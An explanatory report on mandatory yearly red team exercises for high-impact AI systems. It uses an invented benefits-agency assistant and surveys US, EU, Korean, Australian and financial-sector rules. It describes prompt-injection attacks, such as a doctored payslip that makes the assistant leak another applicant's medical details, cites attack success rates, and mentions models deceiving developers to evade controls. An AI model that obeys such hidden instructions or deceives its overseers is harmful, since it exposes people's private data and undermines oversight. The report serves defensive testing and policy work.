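# Annual red team exercises for high-impact AI systems: design, test environments and deadlines for fixing what they find

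## What a red team exercise on an AI system is

A red team exercise is an authorised, time-limited attempt to make a system fail or cause harm, in which testers act as an adversary or a careless user would. Organisations have long run such exercises on their computer networks. Some rules and proposals now call for annual exercises on AI systems that strongly affect people's rights or safety. Testers would work in a copy of the running system that holds no real records, and the organisation would have to fix the problems they find by a deadline. As of late 2026, no law in force seems to combine all of these elements. They are spread across binding and advisory rules, and a few exist only in bills.

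In an invented example, a public agency that pays housing and disability benefits uses an AI assistant to help process applications. Applicants upload payslips, tenancy agreements and doctors' letters. The benefits assistant reads these documents, looks up the applicant's case file, drafts a decision, and sends the decision letter once a caseworker has approved the draft. Its language model comes from an outside company, the developer. The agency is the deployer, the organisation that puts the AI system to use. The agency wrote the model's standing instructions, chose the filters, connected the case files and the mail system, and decided what the assistant may open or send.

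A tester might attack the benefits assistant through prompt injection, which means placing text in a system's input, or in material it reads, that makes it follow the attacker's instructions. An applicant could hide such text in a payslip, and if the attack worked, a letter might go out containing someone else's medical details. Another tester might act as a tired applicant and upload a blurred scan of the wrong form, to learn whether the assistant then recommends stopping a legitimate payment. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), who describe Microsoft's red team work on more than 100 generative AI products, include careless users as well as hostile ones among the people a red team may imitate.

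Official definitions agree that a red team exercise is adversarial but differ on much else. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *red team exercise* in its glossary as a simulated attempt "to compromise organizational missions or business processes" under real-world conditions. *AI Red Teaming*, a post by Spring and Bawa for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines AI red teaming as evaluation by a third party, which would seem to rule out Microsoft's in-house team. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), a bill, would require "a controlled environment simulating real-world conditions". International standards bodies are working on common definitions in *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, which DIN, the German standards body, lists as a project begun in April 2025. NIST's wording is probably the most useful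 for a deploying agency, because it focuses testers on the agency's job of paying the right people the right amount and keeping their records private.

Red teaming comes from war games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. By the 1960s the US military was using the term "red team" for people who modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). The National Security Agency applied the idea to classified computer systems in the 1980s, and hired "tiger teams" did similar work in the 1990s. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) proposed red teaming for AI, and asked whether such exercises could find most serious weaknesses or whether there was too much to attack. Public interest came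 with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red team exercise until then. The US government ordered developers to share the results of red team safety tests but, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) notes, has since rescinded the order.

### How it differs from other kinds of checking

A deployer may already pay for several kinds of review, and vendors sometimes sell one under the name of another.

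| Method | What people do | What it can show that the others cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Red team exercise | Testers pursue a harmful goal by any permitted route | Whether small weaknesses combine into real harm, and whether the defenders notice |
| Penetration test | Specialists search a defined technical target for exploitable weaknesses | How well that one target resists intrusion, examined in depth |
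| Benchmark | Engineers run a fixed set of inputs and score the outputs | How one model or version compares with another on identical questions |
| Audit | Reviewers compare records and practices with a rule or standard | Whether the organisation did what it was bound to do |
| Impact assessment | The deployer sets out the purpose, benefits and likely harms of a use | Whether the use is worth its risks, and who accepted them |

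A red team exercise is most similar to a penetration test. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, NIST's catalogue of security controls, describes both. In its description of a penetration test, skilled people try to break into a system or one of its components within set limits of time, resources and skill. Its description of a red team exercise adds attacks on people, by email, by telephone or in conversation, and a test of the organisation's ability to defend itself. A penetration tester might report that an agency's upload page accepts a dangerous type of file. A red team would also check whether anyone at the agency notices forty unusual letters going out in one afternoon. Financial regulators use the term "threat-led penetration test" for a kind of red team exercise in which testers attack a financial firm's live systems, using intelligence about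 real attackers.

A red team exercise tests whether anyone notices an attack, which can matter more than whether the attackers get in. In 2022 a CISA red team attacked a large critical infrastructure organisation with many sites. According to WTOP (2026), the testers gained a foothold, moved between sites and came close to sensitive business systems. Multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, stopped them at one of these systems, but the organisation never detected their wider activity, even when they tried to provoke a response. An audit could have confirmed that the organisation had monitoring tools and procedures for using them, but it took an attack to show that nobody would respond.

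Red teaming has become harder to distinguish from benchmarking, because automated tools can now run thousands of stored attacks on a model and produce a score. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes the confusion this has caused over what counts as red teaming. A workable test is whether the attacker adapts. A red team tester changes the next attempt in light of the last one, whereas a benchmark has to keep its questions fixed so that scores stay comparable. The same work cites critics who argue, drawing partly on the DEF CON event, that red teaming cannot properly assess the harms that arise once people use AI in society. This criticism has some merit, because two weeks of attacks on the benefits assistant would be unlikely to reveal that it turns down applicants with foreign documents slightly too often over a year. The agency would need statistics on its real decisions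 to detect that pattern.

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), lists what US federal agencies must include in the impact assessment they complete before deploying high-impact AI: the purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, a schedule for reassessment, comments from a reviewer who took no part in development, and the signature of the person who accepts the risk. These are mostly claims. An agency could fill in every part honestly and still be wrong about whether its filter catches hidden instructions, which a red team exercise would test.

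### Why the target is the system

An AI system is a model together with its instructions, filters, data sources, tools, permissions and human reviewers. OMB defines the model as the part of an information system that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. The legal definition of an AI system that OMB uses mentions only software and tools, but the test should also include the caseworker who reviews the model's drafts, because a bad draft often does no harm until a caseworker approves it.

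A model's attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, can vary greatly with the model's environment and safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic published these rates for its model Claude Opus 4.6, and VentureBeat compared the figures for prompt injection. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

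Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. The route of attack still matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly in the chat, but on 3.77% when the malicious instructions were in content it was processing as an agent. OpenAI used different attacks for the two figures, so their ratio means little. Still, an agency that looked only at the chat figure would be badly misled, because the benefits assistant takes most of its input from documents that strangers upload.

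The standing instructions given to a model also affect test results. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the company's own website, where those instructions include safety rules, than through the programming interface without them. A deployer that builds on the interface alone has to write its own safety rules, and the model remains untested with those rules until the deployer tests it.

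Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that attackers target the weakest part of a system, whether or not it counts as AI. Parts that are each safe alone can be vulnerable together, but with proper controls, people can also build a secure system from insecure parts. This helps deployers, who usually cannot retrain the model they rent. If the benefits assistant can open only the file of the applicant whose claim it is handling, a successful prompt injection cannot fetch another applicant's file. Sinha and colleagues also argue that an attacker's path runs through both AI and ordinary software. For a system already in use, that seems a good reply to researchers who would prefer separate institutions and procedures for AI flaws because they think the two differ in kind.

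Testing practice does not yet reflect this argument. The same work draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional cyber red teams. All the AI papers reported an attack on an AI component, but none of the cyber papers did. The AI papers did not report the planning with the host organisation, the scanning or the attacks on ordinary software that make up much of a cyber exercise.

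If a system can use tools, testers also have to check its actions as well as its replies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a test for harmful text would miss an assistant that answers politely while sending data out through a tool. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends recording everything the system does during an attack, including its tool calls and its memory reads and writes.

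### Who takes part

The deployer commissions the exercise and is responsible for what happens afterwards. The deployer and the testers together write the rules of engagement, which set out what the testers may attack, by what means, when, and when they must stop. Sinha and colleagues also propose that the host organisation give legal protection to testers who act in good faith. The testers owe it to the host to stay within the agreed limits and report weaknesses responsibly, but they need not fix them. At Microsoft, for example, product teams fix the risks that the red team finds.

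The defenders, whom NIST calls the blue team, are the people who would have to notice and stop a real attack. At the agency they would include security staff, fraud investigators and, arguably, the caseworkers. Larger exercises may add a white team, which runs the process and sets the rules for everyone else, according to ISACA's *Strengthening Cybersecurity With Red Team Engagements*.

The developer is often absent but hard to do without, because it may be the only party that can inspect or change the model. OMB requires a federal agency that cannot see the underlying code, model or data to test by other means, such as querying the service and observing the outputs, or giving the vendor test data and obtaining the results. Depending on the rule, a regulator may order the exercise, supervise it, read the report, or do none of these.

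### What counts as high-impact

The term "high-impact AI" comes from US federal policy. OMB defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision or action that has a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on civil rights, privacy, health, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, employment or critical government services. The label applies to a particular use, so a model that is not high-impact when it summarises staff meetings can be high-impact when it ranks patients for treatment.

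OMB also lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, screening applicants for federal jobs, and deciding whether a person remains eligible for a government benefit. The benefits assistant would fall under the last of these if a federal agency used it. An official who determined that it was not high-impact would have to put that in writing for the agency's Chief AI Officer.

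Human oversight does not by itself take a use out of the high-impact category, so the caseworker's approval would not exempt the benefits assistant. It is harder to say what "a principal basis" means in practice. If caseworkers decided every claim from the papers and used the assistant only to word the letter, the agency could argue that the assistant's output was not a principal basis for the decision. A red team could check that argument by slipping wrong drafts into the queue and counting how many the caseworkers sign.

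The definition covers federal executive agencies but excludes national security systems. OMB lists deliberate manipulation of AI, inaccurate output and use for tasks that the AI does badly among the sources of risk, so its view of risk includes both the hostile applicant and the blurred scan.

### The cycle

Majumdar and colleagues complain that most AI red teaming starts too late, on products that someone has already built, when it should question the design from the outset. A yearly exercise on a system in use cannot meet that objection, although its findings can feed into the next version. They also warn that without tracking, repair and verification the whole thing becomes a performance. A full exercise therefore runs through seven steps:

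1. **Scope.** The deployer and the testers choose the target and the harms that matter, and agree the rules of engagement.
2. **Build the environment.** Engineers set up a test environment, a separate copy of the system in which attacks cannot reach real people, records or outside services. It should match production, the running system that real users and real cases depend on, but contain no live data, meaning real records of real people or operations.
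3. **Attack.** The testers try to cause the chosen harms, by hand and with automated tools.
4. **Score.** They work out attack success rates and write up each finding, a documented, reproducible failure with its conditions, effect and severity.
5. **Report.** The deployer receives the findings and decides what to do about each.
6. **Fix.** Remediation means removing a weakness or reducing its risk to an accepted level. The remediation window is the time allowed for this, counted from a defined starting event. A named official accepts the residual risk, which is whatever remains.
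7. **Retest.** The testers attack the repaired system again, with variations on the original attack as well as the original.

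## Which rules require red teaming, and of whom

No rule in force, and no bill now before the US Congress, appears to require yearly red teaming of high-impact AI systems in a production-like test environment, with a deadline for fixing any problems found. The laws that name adversarial testing mostly apply to the companies that develop the largest models. The rules for organisations that use AI in consequential decisions tend to call for testing but let the organisation choose the method. The Australian Government's *Statement 28* goes further than most by naming red team testing, but only as something agencies "should" do. An agency could therefore comply with every rule that applies to the benefits assistant without ever red teaming it.

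| Rule and status | Who must comply | What testing | How often, and in what environment | What must follow a finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US memorandum M-25-21; in force since April 2025 | Federal agencies that use high-impact AI | Testing before deployment, then testing and human review | Agency chooses the interval; no set environment | Appropriate mitigation, no deadline |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk; in force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of the largest models | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing | No interval in the Act, six months for some models in its code of practice; no set environment | Reduction of systemic risks, no repair deadline |
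| EU AI Act, high-risk systems; postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Providers of the systems | Testing against preset measures; resilience to attack | Before the system goes into use; no production copy required | Immediate correction if the system breaks the Act's requirements |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act; in force since January 2026 | Businesses that offer high-impact AI | A risk management plan, no named form of attack | No interval or environment | Action under the business's own plan |
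| Australia's AI technical standard; version 1 published | Government agencies | Must: negative, failure and stress testing. Should: red team testing | No interval or environment in the testing statement | Nothing in the testing statement |
| California SB 53, in force; New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | Assessment of catastrophic risks | With each major new model; no set environment | Whatever the developer's own published framework promises |
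| Illinois SB 315; from January 2027, audits from January 2028 | The same developers | The same, plus an outside audit of procedures | Audit every year | Auditor recommends corrections |

### The US memorandum on high-impact AI

If a federal agency ran the benefits assistant, the most relevant rule would be OMB memorandum M-25-21 of 3 April 2025, which defines high-impact AI. It applies to every executive agency, including independent regulators. Intelligence agencies need not follow its risk practices, though OMB encourages them to.

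Before deployment, the agency must test the system and prepare plans for reducing its risks, and both must reflect the results it expects in real use. This applies even if the agency cannot inspect the model it rents, in which case OMB allows alternatives such as querying the service. Querying is enough for much of a red team's work, since a tester can hide an instruction in a payslip without access to the model's code. It helps less with repairs, because the agency can see that an attack worked but not why.

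After deployment, the monitoring clause requires "testing and periodic human review of AI use cases, where feasible". These checks are meant to find harm to the system's performance or security, including possible breaches of privacy and civil rights law, and to detect changes in the system, its data or the way people use it. The memorandum does not use the words "red team". An agency could probably satisfy the clause with a benchmark and a sample of reviewed letters, even if it tested only with honest applications and so ignored deliberate manipulation, a risk that OMB lists.

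OMB sets no interval for this testing. The reassessment schedule in the impact assessment is probably the best place for an agency to commit to a yearly red team exercise, because the official who accepts the risk has to sign the assessment. The assessment must also cover what happens after a significant modification, which is roughly a change big enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. If the developer replaced the assistant's model eight months after the last exercise, the agency might have to reassess the system before the next one is due.

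The yearly duties that OMB does impose are administrative. Most agencies must update and publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year and recertify any waivers.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they had put the minimum practices in place for their high-impact uses. If a use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The duties are vaguer when an agency has tested a system and found a weakness. It must make "appropriate mitigations", have a plan for suspending a system that performs badly, and stop using the system if it cannot properly reduce the risk. None of these duties has a deadline. Suppose testers show in March that a doctored payslip can make the assistant put another applicant's medical details into a letter. An agency that had never tested the assistant would have to switch it off for non-compliance,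 but no set date would make the tested agency non-compliant for repairing it slowly.

An agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a minimum practice for a specific system. The officer must first determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system, that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer cannot delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days, and must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary of the waiver and the reasons for it, as far as the law allows. An agency could in theory waive testing because it would disrupt a critical service, but a separate test environment would make that much harder to justify.

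Pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if they meet four conditions. The pilot must be limited in scale and duration; the Chief AI Officer must certify it and the agency must track the certification centrally; people must be able to opt in and out where possible; and the agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable. OMB does not say how large or long a limited pilot can be. A benefits agency might start with a single office and a few hundred real applicants, who would be exposed to the assistant before anyone had to red-team it.

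M-25-21 also covers less of a system than a red team would, because its requirements apply only to the functions that implement or rely on AI. Other federal policies govern the rest of the information system. The upload page and the mail server would come under general security rules. The rules for FedRAMP, the federal programme for authorising cloud services, include a red team control. An agency could pay for two tests by two teams, neither of which follows an attack from the upload page through the model to the outgoing letter.

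Military AI has its own rules, partly because M-25-21 excludes national security systems. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists several relevant sections of that law. The Department of Defense has to adopt a security policy for all its AI that addresses data poisoning, which means corrupting the data a model learns from, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to bypass a model's safety rules. A new team has to write an assessment framework with testing procedures. A task force has to set standard requirements for AI sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments for experimentation, training and development. Another section bars the department from eliminating certain existing red teams unless it first gives Congress a specified certification. The summary mentions no requirement to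 red team systems in use every year.

### The EU, South Korea and Australia

The EU AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the largest models that people can put to many uses. Akto's *AI Red Teaming: How to Continuously Test and Secure Agentic AI Systems*, a security vendor's guide, gives the threshold as 10^25 computing operations in training and estimates that 5 to 15 companies have models above it. These companies have had to test their models since 2 August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

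The Act sets no schedule for these tests. Under its voluntary code of practice, developers that have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, should engage outside evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months for their most capable models. They can skip this for a new model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The code recommends that evaluators get at least 20 business days with a model before release and, where security permits, a version with few safeguards. Developers that decline to sign, as Meta did, must show the authorities by other means that they comply with the Act.

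The six-month interval is shorter than a yearly exercise would need, but the benefits agency would learn very little from these evaluations. The code directs developers to four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer could examine all four thoroughly and still not know whether a payslip can make the assistant open the wrong applicant's file.

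The Act's rules for high-risk systems fit the agency better, because they cover AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for benefits. Article 9 requires a risk management process, with testing before the system goes into use. Article 15 requires the system to resist attempts to change its behaviour or outputs by exploiting its weaknesses. Neither article prescribes a red team exercise, although it would be hard to show that a system resists attack without attacking it. A provider that finds its system in breach of the Act's requirements must immediately correct, disable or withdraw it, which is stricter than anything in M-25-21. A successful attack would not always trigger this duty, because the duty applies only when there is a breach.

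Articles 9 and 15 bind providers, the organisations that develop a system and sell it or put it into service under their own name. Akto is therefore misleading when it tells deployers that these articles apply to them. Deployers have lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions, monitoring the system and assigning people to oversee it. But an organisation can be both. The benefits agency rented its model and built the rest of the assistant itself, so it would probably count as the system's provider and take on the full set of duties. An agency that bought a finished assistant from a vendor would usually be only a deployer, and would have to ask the vendor which attacks it had tested.

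These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date is for uses such as benefits decisions, and the later one for AI in products that already need safety approval. Until these duties apply, DORA, a regulation for financial firms, is the main EU rule that requires deployers to attack their own running systems.

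South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, uses the term "high-impact", as the US memorandum does, but defines it by field. AI is high-impact if it can significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in areas such as health care, energy, drinking water, hiring, lending and public services. Businesses that offer such AI must draw up and carry out a risk management plan, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, provide human supervision and keep records. For models above a very high training threshold, operators must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and report the results to the government. The Act does not mention red teaming, require a yearly test or set a deadline for repairs, though a business could include an annual exercise in its plan. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

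*Statement 28* of the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* covers safety, robustness and reliability. Agencies "must" measure how the system performs under load, feed it incorrect or harmful inputs, make its parts fail on purpose, and run it for long periods under extreme conditions. They "should" also try to break its security and privacy protections. For the benefits assistant, the blurred scan clearly falls under the compulsory part. The doctored payslip could fall under either part, because it is both a harmful input and an attack. In practice, a fixed list of bad inputs may be enough for a compulsory test, while the recommended one may need a person who keeps looking for a way in.

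An agency that rents its model cannot carry out most of the attacks the statement lists for before and during training, such as poisoning the data or planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour). The statement's examples of attacks on a finished model are more useful to the agency, and include manipulated inputs and attempts to reconstruct the model or its data.

### Yearly audits and reviews

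Several US states have passed laws with yearly duties, but these are not requirements for yearly red teaming. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 place their main duties on large frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The laws address catastrophic risks, such as an event that kills or injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. They would not cover a benefits system that wrongly cut off a thousand families.

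California's SB 53 requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it at least once a year, and report on their risk assessments when they release a major new model. The report must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but the law does not require developers to use any. SB 53 also makes a developer's own framework enforceable, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promised annual red teaming in its framework would therefore have to carry it out, but it could avoid the obligation by leaving out the promise. New York's law is similar but requires a more detailed framework and faster incident reporting.

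Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit from 1 January 2028. The auditor checks whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, then explains any material departures and recommends corrections. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit doesn't require anyone to attack the model, so an auditor could properly give a clean report to a developer whose model fails half the attacks a competent tester would try, as long as the developer followed its own procedures and disclosed its risk assessments.

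*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force, the SI Force, gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Hiring an auditor does not by itself determine whether the auditor will read documents or attack the model.

State rules for deployers are usually lighter still. Colorado's AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is now a narrower framework focused on disclosure, according to Tech Policy Press' *State AI rollouts are outrunning their own governance*. Colorado has also given staff at 20 agencies 1,700 licences for Google's Gemini, but its guidance has not addressed whether the law covers them. The same article describes California's AI sandboxes for state workers, which run in cloud environments separate from production systems. A state can therefore build an isolated environment for AI,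 but nobody has to use one for a red team exercise.

A 2024 Indiana standard comes closer to the yearly cycle. Before an agency deploys an AI system, a project team must assess the system's maturity and decide in writing whether to proceed, describing any repairs needed. The state then reviews that assessment every year, or sooner if something significant changes. The standard covers more than most rules do, because it applies to the organisation using the AI, requires a yearly review and deals with repairs. But the yearly review is only of the assessment, and reviewers could complete it without testing the system with any hostile inputs.

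### Earlier US proposals

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, proposed mandatory, recurring red teaming for government AI in *AI Red Teaming: Advancing Safe and Secure AI Systems* (2024), a memo for the administration that would take office in January 2025. It wanted independent parties to red team high-risk AI before agencies bought it and again during adoption and operation. High-risk AI broadly meant the uses that OMB's 2024 guidance called rights-impacting and safety-impacting, the forerunners of today's high-impact category.

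Under MITRE's timetable, the administration would survey existing red team skills and begin to establish requirements for agencies and contractors in the first 100 days. Within six months, agencies would start independent exercises and share results across government. Within a year, a new national centre would be developing standards and publishing as much as it could, and every agency would have red teaming in its governance policy. MITRE argued for repeating the exercises because AI systems change and new weaknesses keep turning up, so an exercise makes a system "safer" only in the areas it examined. It did not specify a fixed interval, a production-like environment or a deadline for repairs. It also left out funding, which matters because independent testing of every high-risk system in government would take a lot of scarce specialists.

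Congress considered two related bills in the same year. *Senate Report 118-291* describes the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have made federal agencies test and monitor AI before, during and after buying it, with special attention to uses that affect rights and safety. The report's summary refers to ongoing testing and evaluation, a broader duty than red teaming. The second bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, would have required developers to follow red teaming standards and created an office to review models for national security risks, according to AGORA's entry on it. Neither bill passed before that Congress ended. In April 2025 OMB replaced its 2024 guidance with M-25-21, which kept required testing for consequential uses but did not adopt MITRE's call for independent red teams.

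### Bills before Congress

Three major bills on frontier AI were before Congress in early December 2026. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ mainly in who would do the testing and how much would depend on the result.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The bill is a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, who released an outline on 19 November 2026. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the proposal as a minimum that states could exceed. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three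 but object that most of its measures would not start for 18 months, by which time a developer might have released several more generations of models.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and would rely on independent verification organisations for the testing. Senator Adam Schiff's office announced it on 3 December 2026 in a release carried by Targeted News Service.

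The FRONTIER Act also relies on independent organisations but would set no binding federal safety standards. Its first version, H.R. 9925, dates from 23 July 2026 and aimed for uniform national rules on audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The revised version would leave stronger state laws in place. The July text would require developers to report a model that deceived them to get round their controls, if this materially increased catastrophic risk and happened outside a designed evaluation, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Exempting designed evaluations is sensible for red teaming, because developers would have a reason to test less if they had to report every deception their testers provoked.

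An older Senate bill, S. 2938, is more explicit about attacks. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Under the bill, the Energy Department would run red team tests at least as strong as the jailbreaks it expected from real attackers, arrange independent assessments where feasible and give developers formal risk reports. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the penalty for refusing to take part, or for deploying a model when the bill prohibits it, would be at least $1 million a day.

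All four bills deal with the developers of advanced models. If one passed, the benefits agency might be able to rent a better-tested model, but the agency would have no new duty to red-team its own assistant.

The *American Leadership in AI Act*, H.R. 8516, is relevant here mainly for its definition of AI red teaming as structured, adversarial testing to find flaws such as harmful outputs, unwanted behaviour and openings for misuse. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a looser definition, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) reproduces. It described testing as "often in a controlled environment" and in collaboration with developers. Under the bill's definition, testing must take place in a controlled, realistic environment but need not involve developers. A deployer could therefore run a qualifying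 exercise without the developer's help, but attacks on the live system might not qualify.

The definition would not require anyone to run an exercise, because it belongs to a section that would establish a Center for AI Standards and Innovation to develop voluntary methods, including red teaming. The section would give agencies no new regulatory power and would bar them from using information that companies share with the Center to regulate those companies. If Congress later made testing mandatory, it could reuse the definition, which includes a production-like environment that current rules leave out.

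None of these bills is close to becoming law. Committees cleared 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

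## What mandatory red teaming in finance, defence and cloud computing has shown

Large European banks, companies that sell cloud services to the US government, and the US military already have to let testers attack their systems. These programmes weren't designed for AI, but they have settled questions that the AI rules leave open, such as who may know about the test, how long it should last and who reads the results. Less public evidence exists on whether organisations fix what the testers find, and much of it is discouraging.

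### Finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has the most detailed procedure. The Council of the European Union's text requires selected firms to carry out a threat-led penetration test, a form of red teaming, at least every three years, although a supervisor can ask a firm to test more or less often. Firms must also run ordinary tests, such as scans, code reviews and penetration tests, at least once a year on every system that supports a critical or important function. The European Central Bank's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) explains that red team exercises are less frequent because they take too much money and staff time to repeat often.

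The rules also limit which firms must be tested. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the technical standard that fills in DORA's details, covers firms including systemically important banks, payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years, and the largest exchanges and insurers. Supervisors can exempt or add firms depending on whether their risks justify a test. A recital in the European Union's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022) says that only a small percentage of firms should bear the cost. An annual duty for every high-impact AI system would be far more demanding, since it would apply three times as often and to much smaller organisations.

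DORA's procedure comes from TIBER-EU, a common European scheme for red team exercises. The ECB first published it in May 2018, according to its *TIBER-EU Guide* (2025). The Bank of England launched an earlier model, CBEST, in 2014. National authorities can choose whether to adopt TIBER-EU, but DORA makes a very similar test compulsory for selected firms.

| Stage | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
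| Preparation | The firm appoints a team to manage the test, picks a code name and sets the scope | First documents within 3 months of the supervisor's notice, scope within 6 |
| Threat intelligence | An outside provider studies likely attackers and proposes scenarios | No limit; typically about 4 weeks |
| Attack | Testers pursue agreed targets on live systems | At least 12 weeks |
| Reports and replay | Testers and defenders each write a report, then go through the attack together | Testers' report within 4 weeks of the end of the attack, the rest within 10 |
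| Repair plan | The firm sends the supervisor a summary and a remediation plan | 8 weeks after the supervisor confirms that the two reports are complete |
| Attestation | The supervisor confirms that the firm ran the test properly | No limit |

A firm that attacked for only the minimum period but used all the time allowed for the other steps would need about 60 weeks, not counting the time for the supervisor's approvals. An agency that copied this procedure every year would have to start its second exercise before it had finished planning the repairs from its first. It could save some time by reusing the previous year's scope and contracts, but it would probably have to shorten the attack as well.

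Only the control team, the firm's management body, the testers, the intelligence provider and the supervisor may know that a test is under way. The control team manages it and should be as small as possible. A&O Shearman's *European Central Bank updates TIBER-EU framework to align with DORA RTS* notes that TIBER-EU used to call the control team the white team. According to the Commission, the test is kept secret because defenders who expect an attack are more alert than usual, which distorts the result.

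Keeping the test secret also creates a risk, because defenders who notice the attack may think it is real and call the police. The ECB therefore wants the control team to include people at the top of the escalation chain for security incidents, so they can step in. At the benefits agency, the control team might be the head of the benefits service, the head of security and whoever can stop the outgoing mail.

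The control team lead chooses at least three scenarios from those the intelligence provider proposes. The provider has to include at least one that threatens the availability of a service, one the accuracy of data and one confidentiality. For the benefits assistant, these could be an attack that stops all decision letters, one that changes the income figure in a draft, and one that sends out another applicant's medical details. Each scenario has "flags", which are specific objectives in the firm's systems that the testers try to reach.

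The twelve-week minimum gives testers time to research the firm, get in, move towards the flags and get out again. The European Commission based it on experience with TIBER-EU. Testers who get stuck can ask for a "leg-up", which is information or access that the control team gives them so that they can attempt the next stage. They must list every leg-up in their report. Leg-ups would also work well in AI tests. If the agency's filter caught every doctored payslip in the first month, the control team could let one through and see whether the assistant's permissions stopped it from opening the wrong file. Without the leg-up, the agency wouldn't learn what would happen if the filter failed.

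DORA requires testers to attack live production systems, so a mistake could crash a payment service or expose customers' data. The standard's main safeguard is requiring experienced testers. An external team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each. It also needs references from five earlier assignments and insurance against negligence. Testers may not deliberately interrupt a critical function, and they must remove any backdoors or malware afterwards. The ECB also expects the firm to check before the test that it can restore its systems from backups, and lets the control team halt the attack at any time.

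Few AI testers would qualify if a rule required the same number of years of experience in attacking AI systems. DORA allows a firm to use its own staff if the supervisor approves and the firm hires outside testers for every third test. The largest banks, which the ECB supervises directly, must always use outside testers.

If an outside company runs part of the system, the firm has to secure that company's participation in the test. The company may reasonably object that an attack would endanger its other customers. For such cases, DORA allows a pooled test, in which several financial firms that use the same supplier share a single exercise, one of them directs it, and the supplier hires the testers. Government agencies that rent the same AI model could do something similar. The developer would face one thorough test instead of many shallow ones, and each agency could spend its own budget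 on testing the instructions, tools and permissions it added.

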